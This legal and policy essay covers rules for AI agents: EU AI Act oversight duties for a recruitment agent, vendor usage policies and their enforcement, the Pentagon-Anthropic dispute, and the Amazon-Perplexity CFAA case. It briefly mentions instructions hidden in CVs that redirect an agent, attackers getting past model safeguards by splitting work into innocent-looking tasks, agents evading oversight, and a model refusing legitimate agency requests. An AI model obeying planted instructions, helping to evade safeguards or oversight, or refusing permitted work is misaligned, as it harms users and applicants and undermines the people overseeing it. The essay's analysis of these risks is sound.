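The European Commission interprets the exemptions from high-risk status narrowly, because they remove protections for fundamental rights. To be exempt, a system must not materially influence the decision. Having a person approve the results does not change the system's purpose, so it cannot by itself take a system out of the high-risk category. A provider may rely on human involvement only as evidence that the system's own task is minor.

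Several of the Commission's examples come from recruitment and could describe restricted versions of Firm I's agent.

| What the system is intended to do | Draft classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange interviews from people's calendars | Exempt | It deals only with logistics |
| Check an applicant's professional membership in an official register | Exempt | It confirms a fact and leaves problems to staff |
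| Put details from CVs into a searchable database | Exempt | It organises information without judging it |
| Write a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications | Exempt | A person has chosen the requirements |
| Decide which qualifications a job needs | High-risk | The requirements affect who can succeed |
| Search professional websites and produce a shortlist | High-risk | It filters candidates |
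| Rate applicants' risk from background checks | High-risk | It profiles them |

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or likely performance at work. D's agent profiles applicants when it ranks them by how well they would do the job, so D could not claim the exemption by describing the ranking as mere preparation. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it can be done without judging them or predicting anything about them.

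A system may also lose its exemption by profiling the employer's own staff. In one of the Commission's examples, an employer uses a system to look for inconsistencies in its hiring decisions. The system could be exempt if it studied only anonymous records of finished decisions, but not if it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews.

The background checks in the last row may draw on social media as well as employment and credit records. The table lists them as high-risk, but that does not make D's earlier reliability check lawful. The Commission warns that its examples may still break other rules, and D's check could count as social scoring, which is banned.

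An all-purpose agent is unlikely to qualify for any of these exemptions, because its provider can't easily show that it is intended for one narrow task. Firm I would have a better chance with a separate interview scheduler that can open only calendars and email, but the draft is inconsistent about such systems. One passage denies the exemption to systems that are part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", which read literally could exclude the scheduler. Another applies to agents only if their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The second is more sensible, because taking several steps does not make a scheduler dangerous to applicants. It also prevents a provider from avoiding high-risk status by splitting a ranking tool into small parts that look harmless.

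The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies. Before sale, it must record its reasons, including why the system does not profile anyone, and register the system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities can reassess the decision and penalize providers that misclassify systems to avoid the rules.

### What high-risk status requires

William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* lists the main requirements for high-risk systems: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The law firm finds that postponing the rules has not materially changed what they require. Human oversight, logging and robustness are the hardest to apply to an agent.

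Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when they are trusting it too much, override its results and stop it. D, as the deployer, must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior recruiter who is not allowed to depart from the agent's ranking would lack the necessary authority.

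Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that the provider and deployer can trace problems and monitor how it works. Article 15 requires it to perform consistently and to withstand errors, faults and attacks. D must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it appears to present a serious enough risk. D must normally keep any logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them.

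If D has become the provider, it has both sets of duties.

### Duties that seem to assume a fixed task

Critics of the Act, including Gardhouse and colleagues, object that such duties suit a system that does the same job in much the same way each time.

Robustness, for example, is harder to measure for a general-purpose agent than for a CV-screening tool. The tool's maker can run it on several thousand old applications and measure its errors. Firm I's agent might read each CV on screen one day and copy the details into a spreadsheet the next, so good results with one method are little evidence of how well it performs with another. It might also click the wrong button after the recruitment software changes its layout, or follow an instruction that an applicant has hidden in a CV.

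Logging is technically easy because every click passes through Firm I's program. But a record of the clicks will not show why an applicant was ranked thirtieth. A useful log would also contain the recruiter's request, the screenshots and the model's written output. These contain a lot of personal information about applicants, so D would have to ensure that keeping them complies with the GDPR.

Oversight is even harder, because ranking fifty applications might take the agent several hundred actions, and a recruiter asked to approve each one would soon stop reading them. Nannini and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, could lead an agent to evade oversight.

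Technical standards might eventually supply detailed answers. The Act presumes that a system complies with a requirement if it follows the corresponding harmonised standard, meaning a European technical standard that the EU has officially published. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, is available. For now, Firm I has to work out for itself what counts as adequate oversight of an agent.

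### Setting oversight by the kind of action

The best reply to the objection is that the Act doesn't require a person to approve every step. Article 14 asks for oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and context. Firm I can therefore decide in advance which kinds of action need a person, even if it can't predict the tasks. In D's recruitment office, the rules might be these:

- The agent may open and read applications without approval, and the program records which ones it opened.
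- It may draft notes and emails, because a person can correct them before they have any effect.
- It needs approval before it sends a rejection, deletes a record or changes an application's status.
- It may not open websites or files outside the recruitment software unless D has allowed them.

These rules would work as well if D's accounts department used the agent to prepare invoices, because sending and deleting have much the same consequences there. They also make it more practical to compile the inventory of external actions that Nannini and colleagues recommend, because Firm I can list a dozen or so kinds of action.

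The same paper discusses restricting an agent's privileges outside the generative model. For Firm I, this means the program that carries out the clicks should enforce the rules. If a hidden instruction in a CV leads the model to reject all the other applicants, a rule written only into the model's instructions might fail, but the program can still stop and ask a recruiter.

One weakness of this approach is that the program has to determine what a click will do before making it. The same kind of click can open the next job application or reject the current one. Firm I could solve this for well-known recruitment software by identifying the important buttons, but an unfamiliar website would be much harder. There, the safe choice is to request approval whenever the program cannot determine a click's effect, although this would interrupt the user more often.

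The other weakness is more serious for high-risk uses. The model judges applicants in text when it ranks them, and that judgement may harm an applicant even if none of the agent's clicks looks dangerous. Requiring the recruiter's approval before a rejection email is sent comes too late if the recruiter reads only the top five applications. D therefore also needs a check on the judgement itself. The agent could give its reasons for each ranking, and a recruiter with authority to discard the list could read a sample of applications from both the top and the bottom.

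Controlling an agent's actions also does not solve the problem of behaviour that changes over time, for example as the agent accumulates memories of earlier tasks. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. This conclusion applies only to changes that nobody can trace. Firm I could avoid many such changes in a recruitment edition by fixing the model version, recording what the agent stores in memory, and repeating its tests before each update.

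## Reading a vendor's usage policy and how it is enforced

Employer D may have contractual duties well before the AI Act's rules on recruitment apply in December 2027. Companies that supply AI models publish usage policies, which prohibit some uses of their models and products and set conditions on others. If a customer breaks the policy, the vendor can cut off that customer without going to court.

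### A contract term that passes down the chain

A usage policy binds a customer because it is part of the contract for the service. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* incorporate the company's policy by reference, so a business that breaks the policy also breaks the contract. The business accepts the terms electronically or by starting to use the service, and Anthropic can normally change the terms on 30 days' notice. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement is similar, but if its documents conflict, the customer's order form takes priority and the usage policies come last, so a large customer can negotiate an exception that overrides the general rules.

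Suppose Firm M uses terms like these. It has a contract with Firm I but none with D or User U, who bought the agent from Firm I. Anthropic and OpenAI both address this by making the customer responsible for its users. Under Anthropic's terms, the customer "and its Users" may use the service only in compliance with the policy, and OpenAI's customers promise not to permit end users to break its policy. Firm I therefore has to write Firm M's restrictions into its own terms, and it needs a way to notice and stop breaches.

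The duty can also be weaker. Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers who used its models through Google's cloud required only "reasonable efforts" to ensure that their users complied.

Firm I has a strong commercial reason to take the duty seriously. Anthropic may suspend a customer's whole service if it reasonably believes that any of the customer's users is breaking the policy. Under terms like that, a single recruiter at D who broke the policy could interrupt the agent for everyone who bought it from Firm I. OpenAI's agreement has a more limited remedy, which lets OpenAI ask the customer to suspend the end user's account and suspend it itself if the customer is slow. But OpenAI may also suspend the customer's own access if the customer breaks the agreement, including by permitting the misuse.

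People outside the chain of contracts usually cannot enforce these terms. An applicant whom D's agent ranked unfairly is not a party to the contracts, and OpenAI's agreement expressly denies rights to third parties. Anthropic describes its conditions on high-risk uses as "meant to protect individuals", and some legal systems let outsiders enforce a contract made for their benefit, so an applicant might try to enforce those conditions. But the applicant may not know whose policy to rely on, because Anthropic requires customers to disclose that they used AI but not whose model they used.

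### Three current policies

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect in its present form on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such documents. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November, and the company's *Service terms* (2026) set out further rules for agents. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter and has not changed since December 2024.

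| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for all users (examples) | No illegal activity, weapons development, unauthorised hacking, surveillance, deception or sexually explicit content | No weapons development, fraud, privacy violations, real-money gambling or political campaigning; police and national security work only with OpenAI's approval | No illegal activity, malware, tracking without consent, deception or pornography |
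| Extra conditions for high-risk uses | In eleven areas, including employment and credit, a qualified person must review the AI's recommendation, and the person it concerns must learn that AI produced it | A person must review high-stakes actions in areas such as employment, credit and housing | A person must supervise automated decisions that materially harm someone's rights in areas such as employment |
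| Rules specific to agents | Users answer for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems | Users answer for their agents' actions and purchases and must supervise them in proportion to the possible consequences | None in this policy |
| Who imposes the rules on whom | The vendor on the business customer, which answers for its own users | The vendor on the business customer, which must not permit its users to break them | The vendor on the user directly |

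All three vendors want a person involved when the stakes are high, but they differ on what that person has to do. Google asks for "human supervision" without defining it, and OpenAI asks for "human review". Anthropic is the most demanding. Its reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the output and the authority to change it, and must review it "meaningfully" before anyone acts on it. A recruiter at D who clicks through fifty rejections without opening the applications would not meet that standard.

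OpenAI's rule also suits agents better because it covers transactions, submissions "and other steps" that materially affect a person. An agent that submits somebody's benefits claim therefore needs review even if it has recommended nothing. Anthropic's conditions apply to recommendations, and Anthropic exempts an agent that only carries out a decision a person has already made. It also exempts summaries and internal analysis that are not the final recommendation, so D could have CVs summarised for recruiters who then rank them by hand.

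Anthropic has changed who must meet these conditions. Its *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) introduced them for organisations using its models in areas such as healthcare and legal guidance. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) limited them to outputs that consumers see. The current policy applies them to anyone who makes a high-risk recommendation with Anthropic's products. A ranking that only D's recruiters saw probably fell outside the 2025 rule, but it clearly falls within the current one, which explicitly covers the ranking of candidates.

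A customer also needs to find out which version of the policy applies to it. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the policies that apply are generally those in force when the customer last signed an order or renewed, so some businesses may still be bound by older rules than the ones on OpenAI's website.

Firm I should not copy Firm M's policy into its own terms. If Firm M permits ranking applicants after a qualified review, as Anthropic does, that condition limits what Firm I's customers may do. But in Firm I's own terms, the same words would look like instructions for a high-risk use. To keep its agent out of the high-risk category, Firm I needs a stricter clause than Firm M's.

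### Anthropic's examples of agent misuse

Users have to guess how general rules about surveillance or fraud apply to an agent with a browser. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples in four groups, but the list is not complete.

The guidance first covers surveillance and unauthorised data collection. Users may not have agents monitor people's online activity without notification or consent, or build profiles of them from sensitive characteristics or personal circumstances. D's reliability check, in which the agent read years of applicants' social media posts, would fall under both prohibitions if D had not told the applicants. The guidance also prohibits using facial recognition websites, so User U would break it by having the agent upload a stranger's photograph to one, although Article 5 doesn't stop a private person from doing this.

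The examples of harmful content include imitating legitimate websites, writing phishing material, and impersonating people without their consent. Consent matters for an agent with access to an email account because U may have it write to the landlord in U's name, but not to a neighbour in the landlord's name unless the landlord agrees.

The next group, which Anthropic calls "scaled abuse", includes manipulating online polls, reporting people in bulk, generating fake likes and flooding government services with messages. Some of these would cause little trouble if one person did them by hand a few times, but an agent can repeat them thousands of times. The group also covers running several accounts to get round a platform's safeguards. If a shop allows one new-customer discount per person and U's agent opens twenty accounts to claim it twenty times, U has broken the policy.

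The last group concerns unauthorised access, such as installing malware, making fraudulent payments or using another person's stored credentials without permission. Stored credentials are a particular risk in computer use because browsers save passwords. If U's partner has saved a shop password on their shared computer, the agent may log in to the partner's account and buy something without either of them noticing. Anthropic holds users responsible for what their agents do through browsers, with no exception for actions the users did not intend. This is stricter than the AI Act's new bans on intimate images and child abuse material, which a deployer breaks only if it has the forbidden purpose.

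OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) gives comparable guidance for the company's own agent. Users must be adults, may not hide AI's role in their dealings with others, and may not automate stock trades. They must also involve a human in decisions about matters such as employment, migration and "safety components of products", a list that closely resembles the AI Act's high-risk categories.

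### Where the contracts repeat the law and where they go further

OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* is a help page for individuals, developers and businesses. It summarises the eight original bans in Article 5 and asks customers not to use OpenAI's services for any of them. The request mostly repeats the law for D, but it matters more for U, whom Article 5 does not bind at home. OpenAI's usage policies forbid much of the same conduct, and OpenAI can close a private user's account for breaking them. The help page gives it no new powers.

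The page would make a poor checklist for complying with the EU AI Act. OpenAI describes manipulation as the use of techniques "intended" to distort someone's behaviour, but Article 5 also covers techniques that merely have this effect. The page addresses only customers located or established in the EU, although the Act applies more widely. It also omits the two bans that took effect in December 2026, on non-consensual intimate content and child sexual abuse material, although OpenAI's usage policies forbid both.

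Some contractual rules forbid more than the law does. For example, the AI Act allows a call centre to detect callers' anger. Anthropic forbids building or supporting systems that infer anyone's emotions, except for medical and safety uses, so the call centre would need another vendor. OpenAI's emotion rule covers only workplaces and educational settings, as the EU's does, but it applies worldwide.

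Anthropic also forbids products that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's decisions, whether or not they cause significant harm. The furniture shop's false deadline for a €15 lamp would break this rule, even though the AI Act probably permits it. The rule against exploiting people's "specific social or economic situation" borrows its language from Article 5 of the Act, but it doesn't require significant harm either.

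Other terms have no counterpart in Article 5. Adults may lawfully create sexually explicit fiction in many countries, but Anthropic does not allow them to do so with its products. OpenAI forbids customers from using its models' output to train competing models, which protects its business at least as much as the public. Anthropic also prohibits users from circumventing other platforms' terms, so an agent that breaks a website's rules may put its user in breach of two contracts.

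Contracts can also impose duties before the law does. The AI Act does not yet require D to tell applicants about a high-risk system, but Anthropic already requires disclosure from anyone who bases a decision about a person on an AI system's recommendation. Anthropic applies the same rule in the United States, where no equally general statute requires disclosure.

A contractual rule may also be narrower than the law. Anthropic forbids scoring people for trustworthiness or social behaviour "without notification or their consent". If D told applicants about its reliability check, it might comply with this clause and still break the EU's ban on social scoring, because notice is no defence to that ban. D would then also breach Anthropic's general rule against breaking the law, but it could miss this if it read only the clause on scoring.

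OpenAI's policy says customers may "never" use its services to evaluate people on their personal traits. Read literally, this could cover almost any ranking of job applicants, but the policy also permits high-stakes steps in employment after human review. The two rules are consistent if the first covers judging people by their personality or private life and the second covers assessing their skills for a job, but OpenAI has not said so. A cautious customer would ask for written confirmation before relying on this reading.

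### How a vendor enforces its policy

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity, and has users agree to the usage policy. The policy depends heavily on the other two layers because users can break it without the vendor knowing.

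Enforcement usually proceeds in these steps, although a vendor can skip some of them in a serious case:

1. Automated systems look for signs of misuse in what users ask for and what the model produces.
2. If a safeguard reacts in real time, the vendor may block or limit the answer at once, before any employee has seen it.
3. Staff review suspicious activity. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes a combination of automated systems and human review, with a notice to the user once Google confirms a violation.
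4. The vendor warns the customer, slows or limits the service, or suspends or closes the account.
5. In some cases the vendor reports what it found to the authorities.

Anthropic states that a blocked answer does not by itself mean that the user has broken the policy. This is fair, since a security researcher and a criminal may ask almost the same question. Researchers in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for access with adjusted safeguards. A block may also interrupt an agent in the middle of a task. If it stops U's agent after payment but before the agent has entered the delivery address, U has to notice and finish the order by hand. Firm I should therefore design its program to tell the user what the agent had done before it stopped.

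Vendors have broad power to suspend access. Anthropic can suspend a business customer if it reasonably believes that the customer or one of its users is breaking the rules, and it promises reasonable efforts to give written notice. OpenAI will try to notify a business before suspending it but can suspend without notice where reasonably necessary. Google may respond to repeated violations by restricting the user's Google account as well as their use of its AI products, which is a severe penalty for someone who keeps email and documents in that account.

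Vendors commit to reporting misuse in only a few areas. Anthropic reports child sexual abuse material, and situations in which a child may be at imminent risk, to the authorities. OpenAI reports child sexual abuse material to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. For other misuse, OpenAI's 2025 services agreement allows the company to share information about abusive content after it suspends or terminates a customer, if the law requires this or if it is reasonably necessary to protect someone from harm, but does not commit it to doing so. A regulator therefore cannot assume it will hear about a company that used an agent to break Article 5 and lost its account.

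### Two cases that Anthropic detected

Anthropic publishes reports on misuse of its models. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, from November 2025, describes one of the best documented cases involving an agent. In mid-September 2025, the company detected suspicious activity that it later attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators had used Anthropic's coding agent to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions.

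Anthropic detected the attackers after they had succeeded against a small number of their targets. It then investigated for about ten days, closing accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. It also improved its tools for detecting similar activity. The response was quicker than most legal proceedings, but it could not undo the earlier intrusions.

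An earlier Anthropic report, from August 2025, described a criminal who used the same coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money for not publishing it. Anthropic closed the accounts, built an automated detector for this kind of activity and passed technical details to the authorities. Here too, Anthropic discovered the activity after many of the victims had been harmed.

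Both accounts come from the vendor, which chooses what to publish. They are good evidence that vendors can detect serious agent misuse and act on it, but much weaker evidence of how often vendors do so, because nobody outside the company can count the cases it missed.

### What vendors cannot see or stop

The spies in the first case got past the model's training by dividing the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and pretending to do defensive testing for a security company. The same method would work for less serious misuse. If a customer asks an agent to collect names on Monday, find photographs on Tuesday and match them with home addresses on Wednesday, each request may pass a filter that examines it alone. The vendor has to connect activity over time to catch the pattern. Anthropic forbids spreading malicious work across several accounts, but it can enforce that rule only after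 someone has connected the activity.

Vendors do not always have the data they need to connect activity. In its terms for customers using Google's cloud, Anthropic stated in 2024 that the usage data it received excluded the customers' content. It could see how much a customer used the model, which might reveal a sudden burst of automated requests, but not what the customer was doing. In such cases the vendor has to rely on the cloud company, on complaints, or on its contractual right to ask the customer questions, which a dishonest customer can answer falsely.

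D has good reasons not to want Firm M to store screenshots full of applicants' personal details, and data protection law limits such storage anyway. But the same confidentiality protects both a careful employer and one that is secretly reading its workers' emotions. Firm I can reduce the problem by running some checks inside its own program, where it can stop a forbidden action without sending Firm M a record of it.

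Vendors cannot apply most of these measures to open-weight models. If Firm I downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, the model's developer has no account to suspend and receives no requests to examine. A licence may still forbid certain uses, but the developer would have to discover a breach before it could sue. Suspension is also less effective against determined people because they can switch to an open-weight model, though switching takes time and often means using a less capable model.

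A vendor's safeguards can also block legitimate users. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency's legitimate work presumably resembles what the safeguards are meant to prevent. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem. A small firm might wait much longer for a similar fix.

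OpenAI and Google both offer appeals. The contract gives a business little other protection, because Anthropic excludes liability for losses from a suspension. A customer with a dispute must normally try to settle it informally for 45 days before starting arbitration, though it can seek urgent court orders sooner. A company whose product depends on one model could lose many of its customers in that time. Firm I would do well to keep a second model ready and to negotiate a clause requiring Firm M to suspend only the offending user where possible.

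### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Most customers must accept a vendor's policy or go elsewhere, but the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, was powerful enough to try another approach.

The department had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025. Its terms were looser than the commercial ones and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but they still restricted mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that these two limits were "purely contractual." Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see directly how the department used the model. A monitoring tool recorded risk scores, but Anthropic had no access to them and the tool could not intervene.

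In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to replace the restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other limits but refused to drop these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law was not written with AI surveillance in mind. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told his staff that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications, according to a court statement quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

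On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the department later ordered its own offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

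The department relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court. Anthropic won the first case on 27 August 2026, when the district court in California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond, and violated the statute behind the designation. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic kept secret access to its models after delivery. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The judge accepted that the department could choose its vendors, but not that it could punish one for public criticism.

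Anthropic lost the second case on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the department's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain under a 2018 procurement law. The majority found "ample support" for the view that continued use of Claude was a national security risk. The court had explained part of the concern in April, when it refused to suspend the designation. The department relied on Anthropic for regular updates, the updated model contained safeguards against uses Anthropic considered harmful, and the two sides already disagreed about what the policy allowed. The September ruling did not overturn the California judgment, which concerned a different statute.

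It is fair to ask whether a supplier should have this kind of control. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington, objects to a supplier "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". That objection is a good reason for the department to switch suppliers, which Anthropic repeatedly offered to help it do, but a much weaker reason to forbid a contractor to use Claude on unrelated civilian work.

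The appeals ruling may not be final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's page *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

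Neither case was about whether the two restrictions were valid contract terms. Anthropic remained free to refuse the work, and the department never had to accept the restrictions permanently. Other vendors face the same choice. Hegseth told Anthropic that its competitors had never raised such concerns, but OpenAI's current policy forbids mass domestic surveillance and requires both the company's approval for national security work and human judgement over the use of force. The people such clauses protect do not take part in negotiating the contract and cannot enforce it. If a vendor gives way, an American who objects to AI surveillance has to rely on the Constitution and statutes.

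## Checking whether an agent may enter someone else's website

Suppose User U has an account with a large online shop and tells the agent to log in and order printer paper. The shop has told Firm I in writing that it does not admit AI agents, but the agent logs in anyway. The shop can't enforce Firm M's usage policy, so it must rely on its own legal rights. In the United States, the first statute to check is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, because violating it can lead to criminal charges as well as a civil claim.

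### What the CFAA requires

The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out what a website owner has to prove in this kind of civil claim:

1. The defendant intentionally accessed a computer.
2. It did so without authorisation, or went beyond the authorisation it had.
3. It obtained information as a result.
4. The information came from a "protected computer", a term that includes any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce.
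5. The total loss was at least $5,000 within one year.

An online shop's server is a protected computer. The shop can add up its losses over a year to reach $5,000, so it would not have to trace that amount to a single order of paper.

Until recently, lawyers argued mostly about authorisation. The leading case is *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a rival social media service, and Facebook users voluntarily gave it their login details. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter, but Power kept accessing the site. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that this continued access was unlawful because Power needed permission from both the users, who controlled their own data and pages, and Facebook, which stored that data on its servers. If the same rule applied to U's order, the shop's letter would override U's consent.

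Later cases narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had looked up a licence plate for money, against his department's policy. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database and the policy restricted only his reasons for using it. The Court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether the gate must be a technical barrier or can be a contract term. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit held in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* that scraping publicly available data is not access "without authorization". A user's agent can therefore compare prices on public pages with little risk under the CFAA, but logging in is riskier.

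### How Comet shops on Amazon

The first appeals court ruling on AI agents under the CFAA concerned almost exactly U's situation. Perplexity, an AI start-up, makes a browser called Comet that runs on the user's own computer. Comet has an optional agent, the Assistant, which shops on Amazon in these steps:

1. The user asks for a product.
2. Comet requests a page from Amazon, and Amazon sends the page to the user's computer.
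3. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers send back instructions on what to do next.
5. The Assistant carries out the instructions in the browser, which sends any new request to Amazon.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity launched Comet anyway and declined to identify the Assistant in the browser's user-agent string, the short text a browser sends to describe itself to a website. Identifying the Assistant would have let Amazon block it. Amazon still recognised and blocked it for a time, and alleges that Perplexity then disguised it. Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter and, in November 2025, sued under the CFAA and a similar Californian statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA).

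On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found that the Assistant entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. She followed *Power Ventures* in concluding that the users' permission was not enough. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), she considered the question close. The order never took effect, because the appeals court suspended it about a week later.

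### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

On 4 August 2026, three judges of the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. They held that Amazon was unlikely to prove even the first element of its claim, because Perplexity had not "accessed" Amazon's computers. They followed *Van Buren*, where the Supreme Court described access as entering a computer system or a particular part of one.

The judges first considered whether Perplexity's servers communicated with Amazon's. The servers did not, because the browser on the user's computer sent every request to Amazon. Perplexity received screenshots, but the user's computer sent them separately, after it had received the page.

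The judges then considered whether Perplexity entered Amazon's servers by using the Assistant as its tool. Amazon had argued that Perplexity's servers were not passive, because they sent the Assistant instructions for moving through customers' accounts. The judges accepted that the servers sent instructions, but held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not "by themselves" amount to entry. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person or a company, and the Assistant was "a tool, not a person". The judges concluded that the user entered Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help.

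This is the least convincing step in the opinion. If the Assistant is a tool, either the user or Perplexity could plausibly be the one using it, since the user sets the task but Perplexity's servers choose the clicks. The route that the requests take can't settle the question alone either. If a hacker secretly uses a stranger's computer to enter a bank's system, the bank may receive requests only from the stranger's machine, yet few people would say that the stranger broke in. Comet's users differ from the stranger because they asked for the visit. The court seems to have needed both the user's request and the use of the user's machine to reach its result.

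The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The same words of the CFAA apply in civil and criminal cases. If Perplexity's access were unlawful, its users might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding and abetting a crime, and the judges doubted that Congress had wanted to expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability.

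*Power Ventures* remains good law. The judges distinguished it partly because the earlier court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had mostly analysed authorisation. The facts also differed, because Power's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. The judges compared Comet with a browser extension in *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), which collected data that Meta had already sent to users' computers. The court recognised that the Assistant does more than collect data, but Perplexity's servers were just as separate from Amazon's as BrandTotal's were from Meta's.

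Amazon's claim under the CDAFA failed for the same reason. That result is more debatable, because the CDAFA also covers "causing" a computer to be accessed and defines access to include causing input to a computer. Those words could describe a company whose servers determine the clicks. The court accepted that the definition was broader but still treated the user as the person who accessed Amazon or caused the access.

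Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the judges either. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, but the judges found this too abstract and thought customers would blame the Assistant for a bad purchase. They also found Amazon's cybersecurity evidence limited.

The ruling is narrow. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had suffered enough loss. It assessed only Amazon's chance of success, based on an early record, and courts outside the Ninth Circuit do not have to follow it. The judges also left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant so that Perplexity itself gained entry.

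Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August, arguing that the panel had ignored the lower court's findings of fact and refused to apply an earlier decision. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court denied the request on 10 September. The lawsuit continues in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The August ruling depends heavily on how Comet communicates, so new evidence about the servers could reopen the question of access.

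### Who should decide whether the agent may enter

Amazon mainly argues that a business may choose whom it deals with. A spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which Amazon thinks should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. In its request for a rehearing, quoted by MLex (2026), Amazon added that website owners are the "best positioned" to guard against agents that go wrong. This is a serious point because an agent with access to a customer's account can order the wrong goods or follow an instruction hidden in a product review, and the shop may have to handle the refund.

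The comparison to delivery companies is less persuasive for an agent on the customer's own computer, because a delivery company places orders as a separate business, while Comet's user places the order from home with unusually capable software. Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature also weakens its argument somewhat, because it completes purchases on other retailers' websites for Amazon's customers.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Perplexity. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and three other organisations joined, contained the technical explanation the judges found clearest. EFF argues that users operate the Assistant, and that large companies too often use the CFAA to bully developers of helpful tools. Developers who ask EFF for legal advice frequently raise the CFAA, even when their product only helps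 other people use websites in a new way. But the argument about bullying works better against the CFAA than against contract claims, because a threat of criminal liability can be excessive even if the shop has good reasons to keep agents out.

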